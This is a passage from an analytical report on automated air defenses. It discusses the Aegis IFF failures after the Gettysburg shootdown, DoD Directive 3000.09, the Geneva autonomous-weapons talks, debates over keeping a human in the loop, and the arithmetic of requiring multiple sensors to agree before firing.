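By December 2025, the US Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the Gettysburg shootdown and had started 15 training initiatives, officers told reporters, including one from TWZ. They said the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. More than 30 warships had taken part in the fighting, so other crews may have been judging silent contacts using equipment with the same weakness. The officers said the software repairs were still in progress.

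The stronger code in Mode 5, which some hoped would solve the IFF problem, does not help with faults that arise after a reply has reached the ship, as Gettysburg's did. The investigators listed "IFF not displaying M5 video" among the ship's faults, which probably means that Mode 5 replies were missing from the operators' screens. At other times the display showed old replies, or the ship failed to match replies with the tracks it shared with other ships. Mode 5 may still work better than Mode 4 overall, since one ship's troubles are weak evidence of how often Mode 5 fails.

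The Navy has published how much it spent and what changes it began, but not whether they worked. It could find out fairly quickly by counting small failures instead of shootdowns. If each of 30 ships briefly lost its IFF once a week, the fleet would have about 1,560 failures a year to study. The Navy could use those records to see whether failures were becoming rarer and how long crews took to notice them. The time to notice matters because Gettysburg's watch did not know that the IFF was down. Crew members had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command, and a software repair alone would not make the next crew more aware of a new fault.

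The Navy also replaced Gettysburg's captain just over a month after the shootdown. That may have improved the ship's leadership, but it could not fix a fault on other ships.

### Directive 3000.09 and its exception for fast attacks

American policy on autonomous weapons treats defenses like these as a special case. The main document is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A person does not have to control the weapon by hand, but people have to decide how, when, where and why to use it. The policy doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, although news reports have often suggested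 that it does.

Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before the force receives it. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. No such review is necessary for a weapon that meets all of these conditions:

- A person supervises it.
- Its targets are objects and not people.
- It provides local defense for a staffed base, or for a ship or vehicle with people aboard.
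- Its purpose is to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers.

The Phalanx gun and a Patriot battery that uses automatic mode against missiles both seem to fit this description. Golden Dome's orbital interceptors may not, because defending a whole country is hard to describe as local defense.

The exception makes sense for attacks that leave people no time to judge each target. Its weakness is that it depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, and the weapon may hit something else. The batteries involved in the F/A-18 shootdown were in automatic mode to defend against ballistic missiles, but their interceptors hit a jet.

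Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's other requirements, several of which would have been useful in earlier accidents. A weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get the operator's input. Its controls should make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 had lost track of that distinction. The services also have to watch for changes in a weapon's operating conditions that call for new tests, such as the decision at Dhahran to run batteries for days at a time.

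A written requirement does not ensure that crews benefit from it. The directive also calls for clear feedback on the system's status, but it was almost two years old when Gettysburg's crew fired without knowing the status of their identification friend or foe (IFF) system.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, still listed the 2023 version in mid-August, and no newer one appears to have become public since.

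Critics want the update to address different problems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to weapon as a weapon system. That would suit the accidents described here, in which the interceptor usually worked and the problem was in a label, a data link or a display.

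Senator Gallego's office announced in June that he had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the new directive would prevent autonomous or AI-enabled systems from firing on American troops. He also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk that an adversary would cause such an accident to make allies less willing to host American forces.

AI companies' own restrictions are also in dispute. In January, Hegseth told the Pentagon to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

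### The talks in Geneva

A treaty could set a stricter standard than national policy. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the convention's review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules.

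Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, so a single country can stop an agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that activists also blamed the United States. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could view it positively or negatively.

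Even a treaty might leave air defenses much as they are. Bode and Watts say people in this debate tend to see them as unproblematic because they operate under strict limits. Bode and Watts disagree, and think decades of using such systems have quietly lowered the standard for what counts as human control.

### Whether a person in the loop makes a defense safer

Bode and Watts argue that human control of air defenses has become meaningless in some situations because the machines are too fast and complex for people to deliberate, and each addition of automation has left people a little less to decide. They want international law to require their three conditions for meaningful control: knowing the system, knowing the situation and being able to question the machine. They place most weight on what happens when someone uses the weapon, rather than on design decisions made years earlier.

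Their evidence comes from their catalogue and a close study of four systems that shot down the wrong aircraft. Like the accident inquiries, it can't show how often control works. If the law applied the third condition to every target, a navy would also have to leave its automatic guns off and accept more hits. With a missile about six seconds away, the crew of USS Gravely had no time to question their gun's choice of target, though they could have understood the gun and their surroundings before they switched it to automatic.

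In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2022) gives three arguments against keeping a person in the loop. The first is that some systems, such as ship defenses that operate at superhuman speed, work less well with a person in the loop. If the person is included for safety but makes the system less safe, safety is no longer a reason to include them.

Her second argument is about how engineers test such systems. Suppose a program identifies targets better than people do, but test operators stop trusting it whenever lights flash in a corner of the screen. The engineers remove the lights, the operators accept more of the program's correct answers, and the score improves. After enough such changes, the operators still approve every target, but the engineers have shaped the display to make them agree.

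This problem is especially serious in unforeseen cases, because a detail that only distracts operators in a test might warn them of something in a war. Engineers who tune a display on expected cases cannot tell which details would do that.

Her third argument is that picking one target is morally no different from marking out an area and describing the targets a machine may attack there, provided the officer's information is equally good. In air defense, an officer who sets the conditions in advance often has worse information, because plans can change afterward, as they did on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown.

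Davidovic offers no test results, but Skitka's experiment supports her first point, since the students in it corrected some of the machine's errors and added almost as many of their own. Davidovic also accepts that a person belongs in the loop wherever that makes the system safer. But a test made up of expected cases will favor the machine working alone, because it leaves out the rare cases in which a person might be most useful. Suppose that in 10,000 contacts a supervisor causes 20 extra errors by interfering and prevents one unforeseen disaster. The supervisor is then worth keeping only if the disaster is more than 20 times as bad as an ordinary error. Testers can count the extra errors fairly easily, but they can only guess how often a supervisor would prevent a disaster nobody foresaw.

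### What each design costs in missed threats

Designers have options other than a fully automatic system or a person who approves every shot. Neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board gives figures for how many threats the alternatives would miss, so the figures in the table are invented. The table assumes nine missiles, as in 2003, and an automatic mode that would stop them all.

| Design | Tornado | F/A-18 | Assumed weakness | Missiles let through, on average |
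|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters approves every shot | Probably saved | Possibly saved | A third of permissions come too late | 3 |
| Automatic fire only during a launch warning | Probably lost, because the crew chose to fire | Probably saved, if the launch was unintended | One missile comes without warning, and the slower mode stops it half the time | 0.5 |
| An operator confirms each target | Probably lost | Possibly saved | Each confirmation takes 5 of the 17 seconds available | 0 if they come singly, 6 if they come together |
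| The system holds fire when unsure | Probably lost, because it met every criterion | Unclear | 5 percent of missiles look doubtful, and checking takes too long | 0.45 |
| A second, independent sensor has to agree | Saved, if the battery could reach it | Probably saved | The sensor overlooks 2 percent of missiles | 0.18 |

With other assumptions, the order would change. A fast headquarters could easily do better than an unreliable warning system.

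Limiting when and where a system can fire automatically doesn't weaken the defense if the attack comes when and where commanders expect it. The limits fail against a surprise attack, when people are also least ready to take over. Closing an area to friendly aircraft also may not keep out a pilot in trouble, like the one who entered the closed area at the hypothetical port.

Aegis is more flexible than Patriot. Davidovic describes four levels of autonomy, which a ship's commander can assign to different kinds of threat. The commander might let the system fire by itself at one kind of missile and require approval for everything else. Like Patriot's two modes, this relies on threats being labeled correctly and on people remembering which setting is active.

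The delay from adding Hawley's decision leverage points, where an operator can step in, depends on the number of targets. If each confirmation takes five seconds and only 17 seconds are available, an operator can approve firing on three missiles in a salvo of nine, and the other six get through. Approving the whole group at once would solve that, but it would also approve firing on any friendly jet the software had put in the group.

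How much doubt should stop a shot depends on how harmful it would be to let a missile through compared with shooting at something harmless. Holding fire when unsure adds little risk if real missiles are rarely hard to identify. But an enemy who learns of the policy can make its missiles hard to identify on purpose, perhaps by having them fly like airliners for a while.

An independent second check does best in the table, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose each of two sensors mistakes a share *a* of friendly aircraft for missiles and overlooks a share *m* of real missiles. If their errors are independent and both have to agree before the system fires:

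friendly aircraft mistaken for missiles = *a*²

missiles overlooked = 1 − (1 − *m*)²

If each sensor mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile and misses 2 percent of real missiles, and the sensors err independently, requiring two to agree before firing cuts mistaken identifications to one in a million but roughly doubles missed missiles to 4 percent. Adding a third sensor and firing when any two agree makes both errors rarer than they are with a single sensor. About three friendly aircraft in a million would be mistaken for missiles, and 0.12 percent of real missiles would be missed.

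These gains disappear quickly if the sensors share a cause of error, as the Patriot radars that reported a missile before the F/A-18 shootdown may have done. If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's mistakes about friendly aircraft, the two together still misidentify one friendly aircraft in 2,000. A satellite that detects the heat of a launch would have been a much better check on a supposed ballistic missile, and a list of returning flights a better check on the Tornado.

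An enemy will also try to jam or destroy the extra sensors. If a defense loses one of its three sensors, it can still require the other two to agree, and will overlook about 4 percent of missiles. If it loses two, it has to fire based on a single sensor or not fire at all, much like the isolated crew that shot down the Tornado.
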